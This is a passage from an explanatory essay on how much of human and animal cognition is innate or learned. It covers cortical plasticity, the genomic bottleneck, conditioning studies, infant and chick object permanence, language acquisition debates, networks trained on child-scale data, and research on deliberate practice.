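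Touch and echoes both carry information about space, so an area suited to vision might handle them with the circuits it already has. Language is harder to explain this way. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that parts of visual cortex in people born blind respond to the structure and meaning of sentences. Bedny has since argued that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

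Makin and Krakauer reject the idea that an area of cortex can take on a new kind of computation after losing its usual input, at any stage of life, including infancy. They argue that most of the neocortex receives input from several senses even in ordinary people. In their view, when the dominant input disappears, an existing weaker one becomes stronger, and the area keeps doing the same kind of computation.

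An experiment on mice illustrates the mechanism. Each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, but some cells in the neighbouring patches also respond to it. When researchers destroyed one whisker's patch, no additional cells in the neighbouring patches began responding to that whisker. When they also plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on the affected one, the nearby cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly.

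A study of people found similar evidence. In 2008 Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted adults for five days while they learned Braille. By the end, magnetic pulses to visual cortex interfered with their reading, but the effect was gone a day after the blindfolds came off. Five days is too short to grow new pathways across the brain, so the connections from touch to visual cortex must already have existed. This supports Makin and Krakauer on touch, but it doesn't settle the case of grammar in people who have never seen. There, their explanation requires visual cortex to have had a suitable computation from the start, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

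### Why the areas lie in the same places

Anatomists have found the same cortical areas in much the same places across human brains, and similar layouts in other species. Vision, for example, sits at the back of nearly everybody's head. This is a puzzle if the cortex is a general learner, since one might expect a general learner to arrange itself differently each time.

Cannell argues that each function develops in much the same place in everyone because its inputs arrive there. Fibres from the eye reach the same part of the cortex in each person, so that part learns to see. The ferret experiments support him, since the visual function moved when the fibres were moved. His explanation works less well for areas far from any sense organ, such as those that handle language, usually in the left hemisphere. To explain where these areas develop, he has to rely on long-range connections that genes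 lay out in advance. But a common location doesn't require a module that evolved for the task, since even reading, a recent invention, occupies much the same area in most readers.

Similar locations are therefore good evidence for innate wiring between areas but much weaker evidence for innate knowledge inside them. Evidence from brain damage has a similar weakness. Carruthers mentions a man who had lost most of his grammar but could still reason about other people's thoughts and find the fault in a complicated machine. His grammar and mechanical reasoning must depend on different brain tissue, but that would also be true if he had learned both by one general procedure and stored them in different places.

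Carruthers considers evidence about plasticity irrelevant because his modules are learning mechanisms that develop on a genetic timetable, rather than pieces of tissue that are ready at birth. Where they end up in the brain is secondary to him. The ferret experiments therefore don't undermine his theory, but for the same reason the anatomical map gives it little support.

### What three billion base pairs can specify

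Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each takes one of four forms and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives the genome a capacity of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Even if the whole genome were devoted to synapses, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them. A full wiring list would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so the list would need about 3.7×10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

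The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The limit does not apply to every animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of the same kind would take around 58,000 bits, far less than the roughly 200 million its genome can hold.

Because of this shortfall, the human genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. Learning doesn't have to supply the rest, though, because a short rule can lay down a billion connections, for example by linking every cell of one type to its nearest neighbours of another. Experience doesn't have to fill in whatever the genome leaves out either, since many synapses may be random or redundant. To supply just one bit for each of 10^14 synapses over thirty years, experience would have to deliver more than 100,000 useful bits every second, which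 may be possible, since the eyes alone take in a great deal.

The arithmetic also leaves room for many modules. If only 1 per cent of the genome's capacity specified a thousand of them, each would get 60,000 bits, about as much as 1,200 words of plain text. That is far too little for a finished body of knowledge, but it might be plenty for a learning mechanism with a few built-in assumptions about its subject. Carruthers similarly replies that the shortage of genes is a much weaker objection if modules are learning mechanisms.

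Zador and Cannell draw nearly opposite conclusions from the limit on how much information the genome can hold. Cannell thinks the limit favours a short program for general learning, though he admits that this is hard to quantify. Zador stresses how much animals can do with hardly any experience, such as a colt walking within hours of birth. He concludes that evolution has found compact wiring rules that produce useful behaviour almost at once, and that much of what looks like quick learning depends on them.

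Alexei Koulakov, Zador and colleagues tested whether such compression is feasible in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each neuron in a large artificial network a binary label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million connections between them, but ten binary digits are enough to give every neuron in a layer its own label, so a small network that takes in twenty digits can replace a list of a million connection strengths.

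The researchers trained the large network on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the trained connections, and used it to build the next large network. In several standard designs, they compressed the connections by several orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform almost as well before any training as fully trained ones. On the more complex problems, the compression also improved transfer to new tasks. These results show that, in principle, a small amount of information can encode innate ability. They don't show how much of the human genome's limited information evolution used this way, because the networks and their tasks were far simpler than a brain and the problems it faces in life.

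### A learner and its built-in teacher

The two models look less opposed if they describe different parts of the brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes such a division in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). He assigns the cortex, the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum to a "learning subsystem", which he estimates makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. He argues that all three learn from scratch, so at first their output is no more useful to the animal than chance. He assigns the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, to a "steering subsystem", which works from birth and is largely hardwired. Byrnes presents all this as a hypothesis and says he isn't sure how widely neuroscientists share it.

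Learning from scratch, in his sense, doesn't require a uniform cortex. Each of 50,000 patches of cortex could have a different learning procedure and still start with no useful content. He also distinguishes it from plasticity. If a connection in a rat's brain strengthens each time the rat wins a fight, and makes the rat more aggressive, the connection is plastic, but it works more like a counter than a learning procedure.

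Learning from scratch is also compatible with innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The learning subsystem could find, by trial and error, how to produce a song that the brainstem recognises as good. Every bird of the species would end up singing the right song, and we would rightly call it innate even though each bird had learned it.

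The steering subsystem therefore matters much more than its share of brain volume suggests. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes it as a teacher that evolution built into the same brain as the learner. This teacher rewards humans for attending to faces and voices, and might reward young squirrels for taking an interest in acorns. On this account, the cortex that lets humans learn social deception has much the same structure as the one that lets squirrels learn to bury nuts.

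A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, even though nothing hardwired in her brainstem could represent colleagues or scientific reputations. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits in the learning subsystem called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem. For instance, a baby laughs when somebody tickles her, perhaps because an innate circuit responds to mild signs of danger in a safe setting. An assessor learns which patterns of thought come before the laughter. As her thoughts grow more abstract, these patterns do too, and eventually a joke can set off the same response. The details are speculative, and Asterisk's essay calls them far from validated. But fruit flies have something broadly similar, in which about twenty types of dopamine neuron send different signals to different compartments of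 the fly's learning centre.

Byrnes predicts that the brainstem and hypothalamus control everything useful that an infant does without having learned it, so newborns should provide a test. He cites reviews concluding that the cortex has little or no control over movement at birth. But the evidence is hard to interpret. A three-month-old baby has been awake for about four million seconds and could have learned a good deal in that time. Researchers have even argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out theirs.

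Maps of cell types also support this view. According to the Asterisk essay, a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex as a more generic learner. More cell types allow more detailed instructions. If genes wire the brain by rules about which cell type connects to which, ten types allow only 100 pairings, while a thousand allow a million.

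But this is an inference from mice, and the data have another possible explanation. The hypothalamus and brainstem also regulate temperature, hormones, breathing and sleep, which might require many kinds of cell whether or not these regions guide what the cortex learns. A count of cell types also can't show that the cortex starts without useful content, because a few types in the right arrangement could encode quite specific expectations.

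### How the cortex might learn

If the cortex does run one general learning procedure, it may be something close to backpropagation, the method by which modern artificial networks learn. Backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Many neuroscientists have thought this impossible in a brain, because it seems to need a separate system to carry error signals backwards. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex gets nearly the same result by comparing its own activity at two moments.

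In his account, the cortex first predicts what will happen next. Many weak connections carry the prediction to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Then a few very strong connections impose a pattern that reflects what actually happened. The cycle takes about a fifth of a second. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, so no neuron has to represent the error itself. A synapse grows stronger if activity rises from the prediction to the outcome, and weaker if it falls.

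O'Reilly cites a recent experiment on this rule. Researchers stimulated pairs of connected neurons in laboratory tissue for 200 milliseconds at a time, either changing the rate halfway through or keeping it constant. After ten repetitions, going from 25 to 50 pulses a second strengthened the synapse, and going from 50 to 25 weakened it. A steady rate of either 25 or 50 had no lasting effect. The result at a steady 50 is the important one, because the traditional theory that neurons strengthen their connections by being active together predicts the greatest strengthening in that case.

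Despite his title, O'Reilly calls the theory the most viable working hypothesis and says it needs much more testing. Part of his case is that only backpropagation has trained artificial networks to a comparable level, which is a reason to look for it in the brain but not evidence that it is there. The experiment shows that some synapses follow the rule under artificial stimulation, but not that a whole cortex learns by it. Even if every area of the cortex followed one rule, Carruthers could accept that, since he allows separate modules to share a learning procedure. He and Cannell would still disagree about how much about its subject is built into each area before learning begins.

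## How much knowledge must be built in

One way to find out what a learner brings to a lesson is to teach it two things that should be equally easy and see whether it finds one much harder. For much of the twentieth century, animal psychologists assumed that an animal could learn to connect any signal with any outcome about equally well, and that they could therefore discover the laws of learning for every species by studying rats pressing levers.

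### Rats, raccoons and snakes

The American psychologist John Garcia came across a counterexample while studying low doses of radiation. The doses seemed to do little to his rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. Their water came from plastic bottles in the chamber and from glass ones in the cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, which the rats had come to associate with the effects of radiation.

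In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water that was also "bright and noisy", because every lick set off a light and a sound. They made some of the rats sick after drinking and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Then they tested the taste separately from the light and sound. The rats that had been sick avoided the taste much more than the light and sound, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, explains that this pattern rules out two simpler explanations. If taste were simply easier to notice, both groups would have learned mainly about taste. If illness were simply a worse punishment than shock, the sick rats would have learned more about both signals.

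Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Its experiment did have a serious flaw, the lack of control groups. Sickness might make a rat wary of any unfamiliar taste, and shock might make it nervous about lights and noises, even if the rat had not learned to associate them. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but wear off within hours. They then gave each rat a single lesson, in which it tasted saccharin or saw a flash and then received either a shock or a drug that made it sick. The next day it received the other punishment, so all these rats had experienced both. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the taste if sickness had followed it and the light if shock had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

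Adult rats might have learned this bias from their own meals and injuries, so Domjan's laboratory tested one-day-old pups. Their eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of smooth cardboard instead of a light. The pups learned to avoid a taste after sickness and the cardboard after a shock, but not the reverse. Pups that young have had little chance to learn about poison, so the bias is almost certainly innate. It has been studied less than its place in textbooks suggests. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full effect.

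Keller and Marian Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, reported a different kind of trouble. Former students of B. F. Skinner, they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for fairs, shop displays and television. They rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a metal box. It reluctantly deposited one coin, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, as a raccoon might clean the shell off a crayfish. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did so eagerly for weeks, but then began to drop the coins on the way, push them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and could not earn enough food in a day. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

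The Brelands found that trained animals drifted from what they had learned towards the way their species naturally handles food, and they called this instinctive drift. Their examples show that a reward can bring out innate behaviour that the trainer neither taught nor wanted. They don't show that conditioning is weak, because they were selected failures from a business that mostly succeeded.

Monkeys raised in laboratories usually have no fear of snakes, but they soon acquire one by watching a frightened monkey. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers in the same way. The researchers filmed monkeys that were terrified of a snake, then edited the film so that the same reaction seemed to be to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other.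 Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one version over twelve sessions. Before and after, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or flowers to get food. After the sessions, the monkeys that had watched the snake film hesitated and showed signs of fear, while those that had watched the flower film reached as quickly as before. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. Monkeys had no general difficulty learning about flowers. In an earlier experiment, they had learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as fast as they learned to use snakes.

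Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that humans have an evolved fear module that responds automatically to ancient dangers and is hard to override by reasoning. But *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes the evidence for prepared fears in humans as varying from study to study, and adult volunteers have already heard a lot about snakes before they are tested.

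The innate part in these cases may be small. The monkeys did not start out afraid of snakes, and the rats did not avoid saccharin until they became ill after tasting it. A circuit that responded to long, winding shapes and made fear easier to learn when they were present would be enough to explain the monkeys' behaviour. Carruthers could call this circuit a module, and Byrnes could place it in the brainstem.

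### What infants expect of a hidden box

The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that human infants start with much more. In her theory of core knowledge, they have a handful of innate systems for thinking about objects, places, numbers, shapes, agents and social partners. The object system represents objects as solid bodies that hold together, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through one another. Spelke holds that other animals share many of these abilities, and that the systems keep working in human adults, who use language to combine what the systems provide.

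Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth on a table through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the infants grew bored. Then they put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one test, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen it many times and the shorter swing was new. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its way, they showed no such preference.

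The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and that one solid object can't pass through another. Critics thought the infants might just have liked watching the screen move. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the tests without first letting infants get bored with the screen's full swing. The infants still looked longer at the full swing when the box was in the way, but they did so just as much when there was no box.

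A preference for movement does not explain why the box's position mattered in the original experiment, and supporters of core knowledge can also cite many later studies that used other displays. But a longer look only shows that an infant distinguishes two events. Researchers have to infer whether she does so because one is impossible, because it has more movement or because she has seen it before. Even if five-month-olds understand solid objects, they have had about 1,500 waking hours to learn about them.

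### Chicks that hatched in the dark

Researchers can control those hours for chickens. Justin Wood and his colleagues hatch eggs in darkness and raise each chick alone in a white chamber with display screens on two opposite walls. The chamber contains no solid, bounded objects for the chick to learn from. They feed it grain because a heap of grain does not keep its shape. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object, so the researchers can show it one virtual object and later measure how much time it spends near that object or another.

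According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), chicks that have seen only one object can recognise it from new angles and separate it from its background. Either they learn very quickly or they have a good deal built in.

Wood, Spelke and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). They raised eight chicks in a world where no object ever passed behind another. When the chicks' own object later went out of sight, they still searched where it had disappeared. Eight other chicks grew up in a world where hidden objects always jumped to a different place. After thousands of such events and no normal ones, these chicks also searched where the object had disappeared.

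This is better evidence for innate structure than looking times are. A general learner in the second world should have learned to expect hidden objects to jump. But the chicks may have had only a rule, such as "go to where it was last seen", rather than an understanding that objects continue to exist. Chicks also walk and feed themselves within hours of hatching, whereas a human infant is helpless for months and has much more time to learn about objects before she needs to pursue one.

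### The speech children hear

Chomsky's case for innate grammar is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It begins with the same problem as the sequence 2, 4, 8, where the evidence fits more than one rule:

1. Children acquire rules that cover sentences they have never heard.
2. The sentences they have heard are consistent with several different rules.
3. The sentences that would eliminate the wrong rules are rare, and adults seldom correct children's grammar.
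4. Children nevertheless arrive at the same rule and hardly ever try certain wrong ones.
5. Therefore, children have a preference among rules that they did not get from the speech around them.
6. This preference belongs to an innate faculty that is specific to language.

English questions are the standard example. "The boy is hungry" becomes "Is the boy hungry?" A child might conclude that you make a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same result for simple sentences, but for "The boy who is smiling is hungry", the first produces "Is the boy who smiling is hungry?" and the second produces "Is the boy who is smiling hungry?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five ask such questions. The children made many mistakes, but never the one that the first rule produces.

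Supporters of the usage-based approach, such as the American psychologist Michael Tomasello, think that children learn language without an innate grammar. In their view, children begin with particular phrases, such as "Where's the ball?", and notice that other words can take the place of "ball". Over several years they build more abstract patterns from many such phrases, using general abilities to find patterns and to work out what other people mean.

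The usage-based approach challenges several steps of Chomsky's argument. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the third step by finding questions of the supposedly missing kind in ordinary texts. Chomsky's supporters reply that such questions are still too rare for every child to rely on. The fifth step leaves out indirect evidence. "The boy who is smiling" refers to one person and appears as a unit in many positions, so a child has reason not to pull a word out of the middle of it. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier gave a statistical learner a sample of speech addressed to a child and had it choose between grammars with and without nested phrases. It selected a grammar with nested phrases. Its designers had included such grammars among the options but had not made it favour them in advance.

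Even if the first five steps are right, they establish only that children have some inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem already implies that any successful learner has one. The sixth step is the important one, and it needs separate evidence that the bias applies only to language.

### Learning from a child's point of view

Researchers can use neural networks to test claims about what a learner must have built in. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 young children. The network is given one whole frame and a tenth of another, taken less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, and the patches of the later frame show how they have moved. To pick out an object, the researchers shift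 one patch of it and see what else in the network's prediction moves with it.

More than 90 per cent of the time, the network could tell which of two points in a scene was farther away. It picked out objects about as well as some systems trained on human-labelled images, and scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a test in which a hand moves objects. A version trained on only 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks.

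If a network without innate concepts of objects can acquire these skills from this amount of experience, then innate concepts of objects aren't necessary for acquiring them. Children may still be born with such concepts and use them to learn the same skills.

The inference also requires that the network had no more help than a child and learned the same skill. A network's failure shows even less, because another design may succeed. Earlier methods did poorly when trained on children's videos, which someone might have taken as evidence that children need innate knowledge of objects.

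Aw and colleagues describe their network's architecture, learning procedure and readout procedures as innate, and everything else as learned. But the procedure for picking out an object assumes that the parts of an object move together, which is very close to Spelke's principle that objects hold together. The researchers suggest that hardwired circuits might do the same in children. They did not test whether the network represents hidden objects as still existing, because that would require a longer memory. Their result therefore counts against a large stock of innate concepts but is compatible with a few well-chosen innate principles.

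Other networks have learned the meanings of words from one child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a single child, together with transcripts of what adults said to him. One part of their system turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike otherwise. In a test, the system was given a word and had to choose the matching picture out of four. It was right about 62 per cent of the time for 22 familiar categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. With 64 kinds of object photographed in unfamiliar settings, it was right only about 35 per cent of the time.

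Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. They trained separate networks for each child. Networks for all three learned to match words with pictures, though the patterns of learning differed from child to child. The networks had no built-in assumption that a new word names a whole object, so a learner can evidently start learning words without it. But the test is easier than the problem of the rabbit, because a network that took "ball" to mean the carpet on which balls usually lie could still often choose the right picture.

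Wood's group has gone furthest in matching a network's experience to an animal's. Pandey, Wood and Wood raised chicks with a single object and trained vision transformers on simulations of what the chicks saw. Vision transformers are networks with few built-in assumptions about images. They learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did, even when the training views covered only 60 degrees, although researchers generally think such networks need far more data than brains.

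The machines did worse when the group gave them simulated bodies and let them move around a virtual chamber. Nearly all the real chicks recognised their object from new angles, but the artificial ones tended to recognise only familiar views. In *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood (2026) argues that perception can develop from a general network inside a body specialised for certain tasks. If she is right, some of what looks like innate knowledge may be in an animal's eyes, legs and habits of approach.

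None of these successes explains the behavior of the chicks raised with jumping objects. A network trained only on what those chicks saw would presumably have learned that hidden objects jump.

### A child's ration of words

Researchers have also tested how much grammar a network can learn from a realistic amount of language. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a smaller division. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds a division for English, Dutch and Chinese.

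*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores for four networks trained on 100 million words. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and a network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The networks scored 74 to 78 per cent, compared with about 89 per cent for individual people and 50 per cent for guessing. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would also give 50 per cent, they scored only 52 to 55 per cent. The networks had learned a good deal of grammar but hardly anything about the world.

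The networks had some advantages over children. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first competition was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter, although the organisers later raised the share of child-oriented text to 70 per cent. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may go through the text ten times, with no limit on computing power. A network can therefore process a billion words in all. It also doesn't have to find the boundaries between words in speech. But unlike a child, it has no parents who point at things and answer it.

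Age matters too, because four-year-olds already form questions in the way that Crain and Nakayama found. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a child may have heard 100 million words by age 13. At an even rate, a four-year-old would have heard about 30 million. It's also possible for a network with a good average score to do no better than chance on particular constructions, and those may be the ones that Chomsky's supporters care about. So the results weaken, but don't yet refute, the claim that grammar can't be learned without an innate faculty for it.

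Large commercial models receive far more text. The same paper reports that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. If a token is about three quarters of a word, this is more than 100,000 times what the 13-year-old has heard, and a child would need almost 1.5 million years to hear it all.

The ratio exaggerates how inefficiently such models learn grammar, because Llama 3 also learned chemistry, history and computer programming from its text. It also leaves out what the child sees. If each of the two million fibres in a child's optic nerves carries one byte a second, they deliver about 115 terabytes in 16,000 waking hours, or roughly the first four years. Llama 3's fifteen trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to only 60 terabytes. LeCun has often used such an estimate to argue that children do not learn from little data. But most of what the eyes take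 in repeats what they took in a moment earlier. And children born blind still learn to speak grammatically, so vision can't be what makes up for the shortage of words.

### Languages that nobody speaks

If children have an innate faculty for language, there should be languages they could not acquire in the normal way. No known human language seems to have grammatical rules based on counting, such as "put 'not' after the third word". Chomsky has argued that language models reveal little about human language because they learn such impossible languages as easily as real ones.

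Recent experiments support him in part. *Anything Goes?* (2025) describes how GPT-2 learned several real languages and impossible versions made by altering them. It usually learned a real language better than its altered versions, but across languages, its results did not clearly separate the real ones from the impossible ones.

These experiments extend one published in 2024 by Julie Kallini and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on ordinary English and on altered versions, including some with the words shuffled and some with a counting rule that moved a verb's ending four words past the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English most efficiently and had the most trouble with random shuffling. The counting rule made less difference than random shuffling. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the team should have compared the counting rule with one that places the ending after a whole phrase, since human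 grammars are built on phrases.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers (2025) points out that random shuffling would make a language hard for any learner, because it destroys the patterns to be learned. He thinks the informative cases are impossible languages with regular rules. Since networks learn some of these easily, he concludes they are poor models of how children learn. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also holds that language models fail to distinguish possible from impossible languages.

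Bowers may well be right about this, but a network that learns English still shows that English can be learned without an innate grammar, even if the network learns differently from a child. The network's success doesn't explain why no human language has grammatical rules that depend on counting words. An innate faculty for language would explain that, but so might the limits of human memory or the need to understand speech as quickly as people talk.

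Researchers can't raise children on an impossible language, so in 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German-speaking adults some real rules of Italian and Japanese and some invented rules that depended on counting. The adults learned both kinds. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for grammar, increased as they improved on the real rules but not as they improved on the invented ones. People can evidently learn a counting rule, though perhaps as a puzzle rather than as language. But these adults had spoken German all their lives, so the difference in brain activity might be innate or might come from decades of using a language without counting rules.

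## How far practice, schooling and deprivation change ability

Whatever ability a child starts with, her abilities as an adult also depend on what she practises, how long she goes to school and how well others look after her. Psychologists have measured the effects of all three. The most dramatic result came from a student who spent two years listening to random digits.

### Eighty digits

Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. Steve Faloon raised his digit span, as this limit is called, from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which he co-wrote with Anders Ericsson and William Chase. Ericsson later described him in the magazine Nautilus as a thoroughly typical undergraduate.

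*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how Faloon increased his digit span. An experimenter read him one digit a second. If he repeated the list correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. For four days he mostly repeated the digits to himself, as other people do, and on the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6, and 1943 became a year near the end of the Second World War.

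Faloon also had to recall the groups in the right order. He could rarely do this with more than three or four, so he arranged them in a hierarchy of groups within groups.

Chase and Ericsson tested this account by giving him lists that contained no running times. At first, his span fell almost to its original level. He soon found workarounds, such as remembering 564 as a converted mile time of 6:04, and his span over the whole session was only 20 per cent below normal. When every group could be a running time, his span rose by 27 per cent.

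The training gave Faloon a technique but apparently did not enlarge his short-term memory. After three months, his span for consonants was about six, which is average. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds between hearing a list of digits and recalling it, he forgot little except the last few digits, so he must already have moved the rest into long-term memory. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (2019) finds similar techniques behind other large increases in digit span, and little evidence that practice raises the underlying capacity.

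Chase and Ericsson later wrote that working memory expands with skill, meaning that experts store and retrieve information about their own subject quickly enough to use long-term memory as working memory. By that definition, Faloon's working memory grew more than tenfold for digits but did not grow for consonants.

Time limits how much anyone can memorize, despite the 1980 paper's claim that there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". A list of a million digits is 12,500 times as long as a list of eighty, and reading it aloud at one digit a second would take eleven and a half days.

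### How much practice explains

Faloon's improvement led Ericsson to look for similar effects of practice outside the laboratory. For a 1993 paper, he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked 30 violin students in West Berlin how many hours they had practised alone each year since they started. Their totals by age 20 averaged more than 10,000 hours for the best students, about 7,800 for the good ones and about 4,600 for the least accomplished (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*). Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that differences in "deliberate practice" could largely explain differences in expert performance, without any appeal to innate talent.

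In deliberate practice, as Ericsson defined it, a teacher sets a goal that the student cannot yet reach, and the student attempts it repeatedly with immediate feedback. The writer Malcolm Gladwell popularised Ericsson's research as a rule that true expertise takes ten thousand hours. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reject the rule. They see nothing special in that number and mention an estimate of about 25,000 hours for winning an international piano competition.

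Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies to measure how much of the variation in performance was associated with practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected figures: 24 per cent for games, 23 for music, 20 for sports, 5 for education and 1 for professions, or 14 per cent overall. Each percentage is the square of a correlation. Among 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, for instance, practice and chess rating correlated at 0.42, so practice accounted for 0.42², or about 18 per cent, of the variance. Players who had reached master level estimated that it had taken them between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice.

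Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of the 88 studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as competitions. They kept 14 studies, in which practice accounted for 29 per cent of the variance, or 61 per cent after a correction for measurement error. People misremember their hours, and tests of performance are imperfect too, so the measured correlation is probably weaker than the true one. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no error:

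0.54 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.78, and 0.78² = 0.61

Hambrick and colleagues object to using 0.60 as the reliability of people's practice estimates, because Ericsson had earlier put it between 0.70 and 0.80 or higher. At 0.80, the share of variance explained by practice falls to 46 per cent. They also note that practice with a teacher predicted performance hardly better than practice without one, although Ericsson considered teacher-led practice the gold standard. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson points out that Macnamara and Hambrick co-wrote an analysis in which practice accounted for over half of the variance in chess players' peak ratings.

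Much of this dispute is about which activities count as practice. None of the figures measures the effect of practice, because children who improve quickly may enjoy practising and so do more of it. The remaining variance is not a measure of talent either, since it also reflects teaching, luck and faulty memories. Ericsson and Harwell add that, apart from influences on height and body size, specific genetic effects have so far explained remarkably little of the variation in expertise.

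Practice could make an enormous difference even if its correlation with skill were zero. If everybody in a town practised the piano for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, though none of them could play a sonata without it. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce massive improvements in one person, but their argument is about why some people end up better than others.

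The latest large review suggests that early specialisation is less useful than many coaches assume. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,839 adults who had reached international level in fields such as science, music, chess and sport. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults in later years were nearly 90 per cent different people. Compared with performers just below them, the world's best adults had practised less in their own field when young and more in others, and had improved more slowly at first.

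These comparisons involve only people near the top, where practice can look useless even if it helps everybody. Someone who gets there with little practice probably had other advantages, and those may also have helped her go further. Early success is also relevant. Güllich and colleagues report that 82 per cent of international junior athletes never reach that level as adults, but the remaining 18 per cent is surely a far higher success rate than ordinary children have.

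The Hungarian teacher László Polgár tried to show that upbringing could produce a champion. He and his wife gave their three daughters intensive chess training from early childhood. Susan and Judit became grandmasters, Sofia became an international master, and Judit reached the world's top ten. The case is striking, especially because Polgár planned the experiment before his daughters were born, but he had no control group, and the sisters shared genes as well as lessons. Other parents may have tried something similar and failed without anyone writing about it.
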